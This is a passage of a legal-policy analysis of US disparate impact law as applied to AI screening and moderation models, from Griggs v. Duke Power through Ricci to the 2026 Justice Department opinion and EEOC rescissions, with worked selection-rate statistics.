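A developer could defend the filter by arguing that identity words predict abuse, which is partly true. Hartmann and colleagues searched a standard hate-speech dataset for neutral words for marginalised groups and found that 85% of the sentences containing them were labelled as hate. If a filter learns from such data to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, it is reflecting a real correlation in the data.

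How often the filter is wrong depends on where it is used. Suppose it blocks all of 1,000 posts that contain the word. If 850 are abusive, as in the dataset, it wrongly blocks 150. On a relationship-advice service where only 50 are abusive, it wrongly blocks 950. These mistakes disproportionately affect gay users and others with ordinary reasons to use the word.

The defence is also weak because a filter can use the rest of the sentence. Relying on identity words makes it worse at detecting hate, since hateful messages often avoid them. On a dataset of mostly implicit hate, OpenAI's filter missed 33.2% of the hateful texts, and Perspective, a comment moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, missed 75.4%. Some were missed partly because they contained cheerful words such as "lucky". A service whose users face real danger may reasonably accept more false positives to catch more abuse, but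 that doesn't justify a filter whose mistakes fall on particular groups.

### A less discriminatory filter

A fairer filter counts as a less discriminatory alternative only if it still serves the filter's purpose. Perspective had the smallest disparities in the audit by Proebsting and colleagues, with a worst result of 1.58, but it misses three quarters of implicit hate, so a service that cares about such content would hesitate to choose it. Changing the threshold is easy, but the effect on fairness is hard to predict. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective became fairer and Google's classifier became less fair.

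Better training data look more promising. Kim and colleagues retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of their prompts. Trained on standard English alone, it averaged 95.0% accuracy but only 68.2% for the worst-served group, and its false-positive rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. With equal numbers of examples from all six varieties, the gap disappeared and accuracy rose to nearly 100% for every group. Even a mixture with 1% dialect examples brought the gap below 0.2 points. Making the model fairer did not reduce its accuracy in this experiment, though a filter in real use would do less well because the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts.

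Even 1% may be hard to find, because African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets for training language models, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Developers can write artificial examples instead, as OpenAI did when it trained its filter on template sentences with different identity words. This training may explain the filter's zeros on the template test, but it did not fix the errors on LGBT terms or remove the disparities in natural text.

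A developer has to find a disparity before correcting it, and the average accuracy of 95.0% did not reveal the 68.2%. Finding a disparity takes a large sample from each group, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes, and the sample has to resemble the people the system serves. If the employer tested its filter on 50 cover letters from each group, it could expect about one false positive in group A and four in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

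## Griggs v. Duke Power and the three-step test Congress wrote into law

Employers used neutral rules with unequal effects long before they used language models to apply them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), 13 Black workers at a North Carolina power station challenged a diploma requirement and two written tests. The Supreme Court ruled for them without requiring proof that the company intended to discriminate. Later cases and a 1991 statute turned the ruling into a test for when an employer must justify an unequal result.

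### A diploma and two tests

Until 1965, Duke Power openly discriminated at its Dan River station, employing Black workers only in the Labor department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965, and the company dropped the restriction that year.

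Since 1955 the company had required a high-school diploma for a first job in any department except Labor, and now it required one for transfers out of Labor too. On the day the law took effect, the company also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. From September, existing staff without a diploma could move up to the better departments by passing the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which was supposed to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. The first Black worker to reach another department, in August 1966, was a high-school graduate who had started in Labor in 1953.

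None of these rules mentioned race, but they affected Black and White candidates very differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. In another employer's case, the EEOC had found that 58% of White candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two. The Supreme Court attributed the difference to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools. Neither set of figures came from Dan River, where 14 of the 95 employees were Black.

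The lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements, although the timing looks suspicious, and the company paid two thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The justices accepted that finding but ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" a procedure that holds back minority groups and is unrelated to measuring job capability. He read Title VII as Congress's attempt to address the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

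The company could have kept the rules despite their unequal effect by showing business necessity, meaning that the rules were related to job performance. It had never seriously studied whether they were. A vice president testified only that the company expected the requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the diploma rule were still doing the same jobs satisfactorily and winning promotions.

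The company also relied on a clause in Title VII that allows "professionally developed" ability tests. The Court agreed with the EEOC that the clause covers only tests related to the job. The agency had warned in its 1966 guidelines that a test isn't justified merely because someone claiming expertise in testing prepared it. An employer that buys a screening model from a reputable vendor is in a similar position.

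Burger also wrote that Title VII does not guarantee everyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that it forbids preferences for any group, minority or majority. Employers could keep using tests as long as they "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract". A general-purpose language model asked to pick "the strongest candidates" might well fail that standard, because the instruction doesn't mention the job.

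### Validation, separate steps and discretion

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court rejected a paper company's attempt to validate its tests, which means proving that they predict job performance. Shortly before trial, the company had hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The scores matched the rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The Court objected that the supervisors had ranked people by a standard so vague that nobody could tell what they were judging. It also objected that the study concentrated on jobs near the top of the promotion ladder, while the company used the tests to fill jobs at the bottom, and that the employees studied were experienced White workers, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not White.

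An employer could easily repeat these mistakes with a résumé model. If the employer compares the model's scores with the annual ratings of its current staff, it learns only whether the scores match its managers' opinions of people it has already hired.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to supervisor in a welfare agency to pass a written test before it would consider them further. It then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than White ones, and argued that this overall result made up for the unequal results on the test.

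| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

By five votes to four, the Court rejected this "bottom line" defence. Title VII protects individuals, and a person who fails an unjustified test gains nothing when the employer promotes someone else of the same race. Federal agencies had been less strict in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. When the total looks balanced, the guidelines call for a check of the individual components only in limited circumstances (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). *Teal* matters for AI screening because the model is usually an early step. If a recruiter later hired more people from group B to even out the total, the 300 people whom the model rejected could still challenge the model.

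Both cases concerned written tests, but the employer in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) relied on the discretion of supervisors. Clara Watson, a Black woman, joined the bank in 1973 as a proof operator and became a teller in 1976, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (1986). She later applied for four promotions and lost each to a White colleague. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for these jobs, and the supervisors who made the decisions were all White. The Supreme Court recounted that the lower courts had refused to consider the unequal effect of a discretionary system and would hear only a claim of disparate treatment.

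The justices reversed that ruling. If discretionary decisions were exempt, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to the test and leaving the final choice to a supervisor. The same reasoning should cover a language model that weighs a whole résumé without fixed criteria. An employer could hardly argue that the model's judgement is too subtle to examine, because the law already lets applicants challenge a bank supervisor's.

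The justices in *Watson* disagreed about how to divide the burden of proof. Four, led by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to leave most of it with the employee, partly because, in the words of the Court's summary of her opinion, courts are "generally less competent than employers to restructure business practices". Three others would have made the employer prove business necessity.

O'Connor's view prevailed a year later in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Non-White workers filled many of the unskilled jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, while most of the better-paid jobs outside the canning line went to White workers. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough to establish disparate impact, because the people on the canning line were not necessarily qualified for the skilled jobs. Courts had to compare the racial makeup of the workers in each job with that of the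 qualified people available for it. Workers also had to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity. The employer then needed only to produce evidence of a business justification. The burden of persuasion stayed with the workers, so they would lose if the evidence left the judge undecided.

### The three steps in the 1991 Act

Congress disagreed with parts of that ruling. Haney López's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* reports that President George H. W. Bush vetoed a first bill in 1990, and that the two sides compromised the next year after the contentious Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court. Congress's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* opens with a finding that *Wards Cove* had weakened federal civil rights protections. The Act returns the burden of proving business necessity to the employer but still requires applicants to identify a particular practice.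 A claim now has up to three steps, shown here for the rule that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove | For the employment-gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disparate impact | The applicants | A particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group | The rule causes the difference between 40% and 25% |
| 2. Business necessity | The employer | The practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity | Avoiding long gaps helps to select people who can do this job |
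| 3. Less discriminatory alternative | The applicants | Another practice would serve the employer's need with a smaller disparity, and the employer refuses to adopt it | A short work-sample test would select equally good staff with a smaller disparity |

The employer has to justify its practice only if the applicants prove step 1. If it then fails to show at step 2 that the practice serves a real need, the applicants win. They have to suggest an alternative at step 3 only if the employer succeeds at step 2.

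Each side has to persuade the court on its own steps. This may decide a case about the gap rule, because nobody has good evidence on how well people with gaps perform. The 1991 Act makes that uncertainty count against the employer, who under *Wards Cove* could have hoped to win on it with a plausible theory about rusty skills.

As part of the compromise, the Act doesn't define business necessity. *Deconstructing Disparate Impact*, a 1996 law article, still called the analysis "controversial" and "nebulous". Courts have not settled how strong the link to job performance must be, or how good an alternative must be before an employer has to accept it.

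Section 102 of the Act provides compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so applicants with a disparate impact claim can generally seek only a change in the practice, a job or lost pay. The Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, so the employer with 1,000 applicants can't add ten points to every score in group B. It can change the criterion, though *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits its freedom to discard results it has already seen.

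### Is a neural network one practice?

Step 1 is hard for applicants facing a complicated process, because they must normally show that each practice they challenge causes a disparate impact. But if they can prove that the elements of the employer's decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the 1991 Act allows the court to treat the whole process as one practice.

Congress had simpler processes in mind. The Act names a short memorandum as its only legislative history on these questions, and the memorandum uses the example of the height and weight requirements for prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). The employer had used both to measure strength, so a court could consider them together.

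A neural network is harder to separate into parts because it computes a decision from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that aren't labelled with factors such as "employment gap". But applicants might not need the exception. The workers at Dan River never had to show which questions on the Wonderlic test lowered the Black pass rate, because the practice they challenged was the company's use of the test. By the same logic, the practice here is the employer's use of the model to decide who advances.

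An employer might object that its model considers experience, education, skills and gaps, and that the applicants must identify which of these causes the harm. The exception would then help the applicants, but the employer could reasonably respond by running the 1,000 files again with the gaps removed. If group B's selection rate rises from 25% to 34%, the employer could argue that gaps are a separable element.

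That experiment is worth running but may not settle the matter. The model could still infer a gap from the dates of a degree and a first job. Elements can also work in combination. If the model rejects people with a gap only when they also lack a recent certificate, removing either element from the files would remove the whole disparity, so each would seem to account for all of it. In such cases the elements look inseparable in the statute's sense.

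The exception fits the internal workings of the model much better than the hiring process around it. Suppose the employer first checks for a licence, then runs the model, then asks a recruiter to review the shortlist. Anyone with an ordinary record of who passed each stage can count the results of each one separately, so the stages are separable even if the whole process is called "AI hiring".

Treating a model as one practice can also help the employer. If the model lowers scores for employment gaps, which hurts group B, and raises them for local addresses, which helps group B by the same amount, the selection rates are equal. An applicant rejected for a gap might cite *Teal*, where the test was a barrier that candidates had to pass before anyone considered their other strengths. That argument is much stronger if a gap leads to automatic rejection than if it only lowers a combined score,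 which is not clearly a barrier of that kind.

In any of these disputes, applicants must persuade a court that the elements of the employer's process can't be separated. They don't have the evidence for this when they are rejected, so they usually have to obtain the model's inputs and decisions from the employer during the lawsuit. If the employer keeps neither, its process is hard for anyone to analyse, including its own lawyers when they have to prove business necessity.

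### Measuring the disparity

The statute doesn't say how large a disparity must be. The best-known threshold, the four-fifths rule, comes from the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), which the agency issued jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio of 0.625 for the 1,000 applicants is well below 0.8.

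Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. Imagine drawing the 340 successful applicants at random from all 1,000. On average, 136 would come from group B, since it makes up 40% of the pool, but the number would vary from draw to draw. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation, here expressed as a difference between the two selection rates. With an overall selection rate of 34%, it is

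√(0.34 × 0.66 × (1/600 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.0306, or about 3.1 percentage points.

The actual difference is 15 points, or 0.15 / 0.0306 ≈ 4.9 standard errors. Random draws would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about one time in a million. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Court suggested that chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations (here, standard errors).

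Both measures point to a disparity here, but they can disagree. The ratio describes the size of the disparity, regardless of how many people are in the sample. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the same difference becomes easier to distinguish from chance.

| Applicants, A and B | Selection rates, A and B | Adverse impact ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 20 | 40% and 25% | 0.625 | 1.1 |
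| 600 and 400 | 40% and 25% | 0.625 | 4.9 |
| 60,000 and 40,000 | 40% and 39% | 0.975 | 3.2 |

In the smallest sample, the employer advances 12 people from group A and 5 from group B. The ratio fails the four-fifths rule, but three more interviews for group B would have equalised the rates, and chance could easily explain the gap. At the same rates and proportions, the employer would need about 170 applicants before the difference reached two standard errors. In the largest sample, the ratio is well above 0.8, but the one-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The Guidelines let agencies disregard a low ratio based on small numbers. Under the same Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

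Models make the large-sample problem more common. A company that screens 100,000 people a year will find statistically significant differences in almost every comparison, and many will be small. A one-percentage-point difference still means about 400 fewer people from group B advance, so it may deserve attention, but the significance test doesn't measure how much.

Both measures depend on whom one counts. Suppose 200 people in each group lack a licence that the job requires by law. Under *Wards Cove*, the focus is on the qualified applicants, who number 400 in group A and 200 in group B. The model advances 240 and 100 of them, so the selection rates become 60% and 50%. The ratio rises from 0.625 to 0.83, above the threshold, while the difference is still 2.3 standard errors. In real cases, expert witnesses spend much of their effort arguing about whom to count.

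The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official backing. In 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines are unlawful, and the OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. The EEOC has sent the White House its own plan to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The three-step test would still apply, because it is in a statute that only Congress can repeal.

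### Where the test does not apply

The three-step test is part of Title VII, which covers employment, and the Constitution has no equivalent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C., challenged a verbal test that Black applicants failed about four times as often as White applicants. The Court held that a racially disproportionate impact alone doesn't make a law or official act a violation of the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose. If a city uses a model to decide whom to inspect or investigate, unequal results alone won't make the practice unconstitutional.

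Title VI of the 1964 Act forbids organisations that receive federal money, including many schools and hospitals, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Federal agencies long had regulations under Title VI that also prohibited unjustified disparate impact. Martha Sandoval used these regulations to challenge Alabama's policy of giving its driving-licence test only in English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them, which left enforcement to the government. In December 2025 the Justice Department issued a rule that effectively ended disparate impact liability under Title VI, as CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reported.

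Housing law is closer to employment law. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas group complained that Texas reinforced segregation by giving too many tax credits for low-income housing to projects in Black neighbourhoods and too few to projects in White suburbs. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act permits disparate impact claims. It also imposed a "robust causality requirement", under which a statistical disparity isn't enough unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes it. Judges should examine this early in the case.

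That requirement proved hard to meet. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it in 2016, largely because the group had challenged the state's general use of discretion instead of a specific policy. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening model could run into the same problem. A claim that the model ranks other applicants higher might be too general. A claim that it rejects anyone with an eviction filing, even one that the court dismissed, would probably be specific enough, but the tenant would first have to find out that the model does this.

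## Ricci v. DeStefano and the federal retreat from disparate impact

An employer that changes its selection process to reduce a disparity can be sued by the people the change disadvantages. New Haven, Connecticut, lost such a case in the Supreme Court, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2026, Justice Department lawyers built on that case to argue that the EEOC's long-standing approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional.

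### New Haven's promotion exams

In late 2003, 118 New Haven firefighters took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to design the exams. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty and wrote questions from the department's own manuals and procedures. They surveyed extra minority firefighters so that the exams wouldn't unintentionally favour White candidates, and two thirds of the oral exam assessors were from minorities. Candidates had three months to study. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 buying the materials and paying a neighbour to read them onto tape.

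| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |

The adverse impact ratios for Black candidates were 0.54 and 0.59. The city's charter required it to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers, so with 15 vacancies, 19 people were eligible for immediate promotion. Seventeen were White and two were Hispanic.

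Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others if it didn't. The city's lawyer told the civil service board that the statistics alone could justify voluntary remedies, even race-conscious ones. The city threw out the results, and White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued.

The firefighters won by five votes to four. The Supreme Court held that discarding the exam results because the top scorers were White was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defence. The city could argue that it was avoiding a disparate impact claim, but only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would lose such a claim. The pass rates alone did not meet that standard. The city would have lost only if the exams weren't job-related, or if it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative, and it had little evidence of either.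 It had never asked the consulting firm for the planned technical report on the exams.

The city's defenders suggested weighting the written and oral parts differently, which would have allowed Black candidates to be considered. They couldn't show that the new weights would select officers equally well. They also suggested reading the charter more loosely so that more candidates qualified, but the majority held that this would violate the 1991 Act's ban on adjusting test scores by race.

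Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, would have required only good cause to believe that the exams would fail a test of business necessity. The dissent pointed to a long history of discrimination in New Haven and in firefighting generally, according to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Rules for White Firefighters* (2009). It was hard to see what would count as a strong basis in evidence if these facts did not.

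Under the majority's standard, the evidence that would let an employer discard a screening model's results is much the same evidence that rejected applicants would need to win a disparate impact case against the employer. An employer that distrusts its model therefore has a reason not to look for that evidence.

Employers have more freedom before they give a test than afterward. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion accepted that an employer may consider, when designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. The Court faulted New Haven for discarding the results after it had seen who scored highest.

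### The pressure to decide by race

Justice Antonin Scalia joined the majority but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the harder question of whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He argued that the provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales" because they often require employers to look at racial outcomes and act on them. He expected a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" sooner or later.

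The employer with 1,000 applicants shows how strong this objection is. It sees selection rates of 40% and 25% and doesn't know whether the model's criteria predict performance. Finding out would take an expensive study, which might show that they don't, and a lawsuit could cost even more. Equalizing the selection rates costs little. If the employer keeps the total at 340 interviews and selects 34% of each group, group A gets 204 interviews instead of 240. Thirty-six people in group A lose an interview because of their group, although nobody has found them less suited to the job.

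The employer doesn't need to be prejudiced to do this, and no official has to order it. Almost every criterion has an unequal effect on some group, so the pressure is nearly constant. The argument is that by holding employers responsible for unequal outcomes, the government gets racial balancing that the Constitution would forbid it to carry out itself. One can't answer this by saying that the law protects only group B, because the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII's ban on disparate treatment protects majority and minority groups on the same terms.

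The objection is stronger for models, because an engineer can even out the results by changing one number. The 36 people would have as much trouble detecting the preference as group B had detecting the original disparity.

### The opinion of June 9, 2026

In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted and applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

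The Office of Legal Counsel proposed to read the provisions as a tool for detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, rather than declare them void. Scalia had raised this idea in *Ricci*. Under this reading, an unequal result would matter only as evidence of intent. The Office modeled its approach on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. *Griggs* is an obvious difficulty, because the courts in that case had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replied that Duke Power's history of segregation and the timing of its tests had at least created a serious risk of such intent.

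On this reading, a disparate impact claim is subject to three limits, each of which would make it harder to challenge the rule that rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year.

Under the first limit, which concerns business necessity, an employer would have to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements would count as job-related from the start. An employer could probably defend the gap rule by saying that recent experience keeps skills fresh, without evidence that it does.

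The second limit is a strict causation requirement. Before applicants could obtain the employer's records, they would have to identify the practice in their first court filing and give facts that make it plausible that it caused the disparity. Someone rejected by a model rarely knows that it contains a gap rule.

The third limit is that a less discriminatory alternative would have to serve the employer's goals equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. A short work-sample test might choose better staff than the gap rule, but an employer could always object to the expense of writing and marking it.

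The Office then applied this reading to the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule. It objected mainly to their validation requirements. An employer that relies on a statistical link between test scores and job performance has to document 34 "essential" items, and the Office argued that such burdens push employers towards racial balancing because it is easier. The Guidelines require validation only when a procedure has an adverse impact, but the Office argued that an employer often can't know this until it has counted its results by group, so the rules bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice.

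It did leave a use for those counts. Statistics can still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination, as they did in *Teamsters*.

### Replies to the opinion

The first limit is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act, which makes the employer prove that a practice is job-related "for the position in question". Presuming that common requirements are job-related relieves the employer of much of that burden, whatever the position. The presumption also covers diploma rules and aptitude tests, the kinds of requirements that Duke Power failed to justify. The Office took its language about "leeway" for employers from *Inclusive Communities*, which interpreted the Fair Housing Act, a statute with no comparable wording on business necessity.

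The Office based its third limit, that an alternative must match the original in cost as well as results, partly on *Wards Cove*. But the Supreme Court decided that case on June 5, 1989, and the 1991 Act tells courts to apply the concept of an alternative practice as the law stood on June 4, the day before. *Ricci* gives the Office some support, because the majority also spoke of an "equally valid" alternative, but validity concerns how well a test selects people, not what it costs.

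The second limit has the firmest basis in the Act, though the Office doesn't discuss the exception for processes whose elements can't be separated for analysis.

Treating disparate impact as evidence of intent is also hard to reconcile with the Act's rules on damages. The Act reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination, which would be a strange choice if disparate impact were only a way to prove intent. Scalia also doubted the evidentiary reading, because the provisions give no defence to an employer that acted in good faith. His doubt left him closer to thinking the provisions unconstitutional, so it doesn't save disparate impact law, but it does suggest that the Office rewrote the statute more than it interpreted it.

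The practical argument is stronger than the textual one, but it has gaps. The Office's main example of an employer under pressure is New Haven, where the Court used Title VII to stop the race-based decision. The Office responds in a footnote that the case still shows the incentive. That is fair, but the Office gave no figures on how often employers give in to it. In the Office's favor, legal challenges to such decisions are slow. The firefighters waited more than five years to win, and they had the advantage of knowing what the city had done.

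An employer can also respond to a disparity by dropping a criterion that doesn't predict performance, which doesn't disadvantage anyone because of their race. Former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows has defended disparate impact law on similar grounds. Under the Office's presumption, the trucking company that turned away women drivers might have kept its test.

Scholars disagree about how far *Ricci* reaches. The law professor Gail Heriot, whom the Office cites repeatedly, has argued that disparate impact liability makes almost every job requirement presumptively illegal. Richard Primus, whose work the Office also quotes, read the case more narrowly in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010). On that reading, the problem was that New Haven hurt identifiable people who had already earned their places, so changing a criterion before anyone has earned a place under it would raise much less of a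 conflict.

### Whom the opinion binds

Executive agencies by custom treat the Office's opinions as binding, but courts, states and private plaintiffs don't have to follow them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses that Title VII's disparate impact framework remains in force and that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. A court may find the Office's reasoning persuasive, and employers will quote it. The opinion leaves out age discrimination because a separate statute covers it and age doesn't raise the same constitutional problem as race.

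Rejected applicants can therefore bring the same claims as before, but they are likely to get less help from the EEOC. The agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year and can demand an employer's records when it investigates one, whereas a single applicant starts with only a rejection letter.

### Federal changes since April 2025

The opinion is part of a campaign that began in April 2025, when President Trump, in Executive Order 14281, told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement as low a priority as the law allows. The Justice Department's summary of the opinion quotes the order's objection to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

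The department's December 2025 rule on Title VI was easier to defend legally, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII but not into Title VI.

On July 6, 2026, the EEOC rescinded guidelines from 1979 that had allowed employers, in some circumstances, to respond to an actual or potential adverse impact with measures that took race or sex into account. According to the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves against discrimination claims by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith. On October 28 the EEOC also rescinded, with immediate effect, its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat arrest and conviction records.

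Two larger changes remained unfinished in early December 2026. One would end the EEO-1, an annual report on the sex, race and ethnicity of a company's workers in ten broad job categories. Since 1966 the EEOC has required it from companies with at least 100 employees and from smaller federal contractors. The commissioners voted 2–1 on July 21 to propose abolishing it (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Lucas argued that the report may encourage employers to discriminate to improve their figures. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, said the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers". Former Democratic commissioners also objected that the agency would lose a critical tool for uncovering patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

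The vote did not end the requirement. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the EEOC must first consider public comments and issue a final rule. The comment period ran until August 24, and the agency had not issued a final rule by early December. Even if it issues one, it could still demand workforce data when it investigates a complaint, as the legal blog Employment Law Worldview points out, and some states, including Illinois, collect such data themselves.

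The EEO-1 would in any case reveal little about a screening model. It counts the people who work at a company, not those who applied, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from it. An unusual workforce might still prompt an investigation that uncovers the selection rate.

The other unfinished change, the withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines, matters more here, and the EEOC has split it in two. One rule would rescind the Guidelines' advice on adverse impact and validation. The agency's agenda projected a final version in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360 reported that the rule had gone to the White House for review, but the EEOC had not published it by early December. A separate proposal, which must first go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records that allow selection procedures to be analysed by race, sex and ethnicity.

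Employers can still find the four-fifths rule in textbooks, and courts may go on treating the principles of validation as persuasive. But if an employer never recorded which applicants its model rejected, its selection rates can't be recovered later, even if policy changes. National Law Review advises employers to keep such records anyway, since they may need them to defend themselves.

### Correcting a model by its group results

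Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants takes the objection seriously but still wants to raise its ratio of 0.625. Its options differ in how directly they use group membership and in how the law treats them.

Measuring the results is lawful. Counting decisions by group doesn't affect anyone's application, and even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts such statistics as evidence. But an employer that has seen the numbers will find it harder to argue that a later change had nothing to do with race. Lawyers often advise employers to run the analysis under attorney-client privilege, which can prevent an opponent from obtaining it.

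Choosing between candidate models before use is probably lawful, though this is now disputed. If an employer tests two models on old applications, they may predict job performance equally well, but one may have an adverse impact ratio of 0.65 and the other 0.90. If the employer picks the second model, every applicant faces the same rule, and nobody loses a result they had already earned. That looks like the design stage that *Ricci* left open. Some lenders already search for alternatives to their credit models in much this way. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the law permits employers to audit algorithms and correct bias they find.

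The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view of neutral measures, arguing that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because it harms the group whose share falls. Read literally, this could cover the choice of the second model. But the Office's third limit treats an employer's refusal of an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative as a sign of probable discrimination. An employer can't reasonably be liable both for refusing such a model and for adopting it. The two positions are consistent only if the employer may prefer the second model because the first one's extra disparity serves no purpose, but may not aim at a particular racial mix. A court would have to use emails and meeting notes to tell those motives apart.

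The choice is riskier if the second model predicts performance less well, or if the employer adjusts it until the rates match. It is riskier still once the employer has told applicants that they will advance. The firefighters had studied for months under published rules. Someone who uploaded a résumé has less to lose, but nobody knows how much that difference would matter to a court. The employer can avoid most of the problem by waiting until the next hiring round to use the new model.

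Whether an employer may remove a proxy depends largely on why it does so. If employment gaps don't predict job performance, the employer has an ordinary business reason to drop the gap rule, and even the Office should have no complaint. If gaps do predict performance and the employer drops the rule only because of its effect on group B, the dispute over purpose arises again. If a model marks down the word "women's", removing that penalty ends unequal treatment of women and takes nothing from men that they were entitled to.

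The 1991 Act prohibits employers from setting different cut-offs by group on employment tests. An employer might argue that a model's score isn't a test, but advancing people from group B at 62 points while requiring 70 from group A would be disparate treatment either way.

| Correction | Does group membership decide an individual's result? | Legal position in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring results by group | No | Lawful |
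| Choosing an equally good model with a smaller disparity before use | No, though group totals inform the choice | Probably lawful, disputed since the 2026 opinion |
| Removing a proxy that doesn't predict performance | No | Lawful |
| Removing a useful predictor to change the group totals | No, though group totals are the reason | Disputed |
| Discarding results already announced because of the group totals | No, but known individuals lose by it | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |
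| Separate cut-offs by race or sex | Yes | Unlawful |

The Supreme Court may soon clarify the disputed cases. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions in Montgomery County, Maryland, where a parents' group says the school system changed the entry rules for selective middle-school programmes to reduce the share of Asian American pupils. The new rules do not mention race. The case concerns what the challengers must prove to show that officials adopted neutral rules with discriminatory intent, and in particular how much the rules' effect on the group counts.

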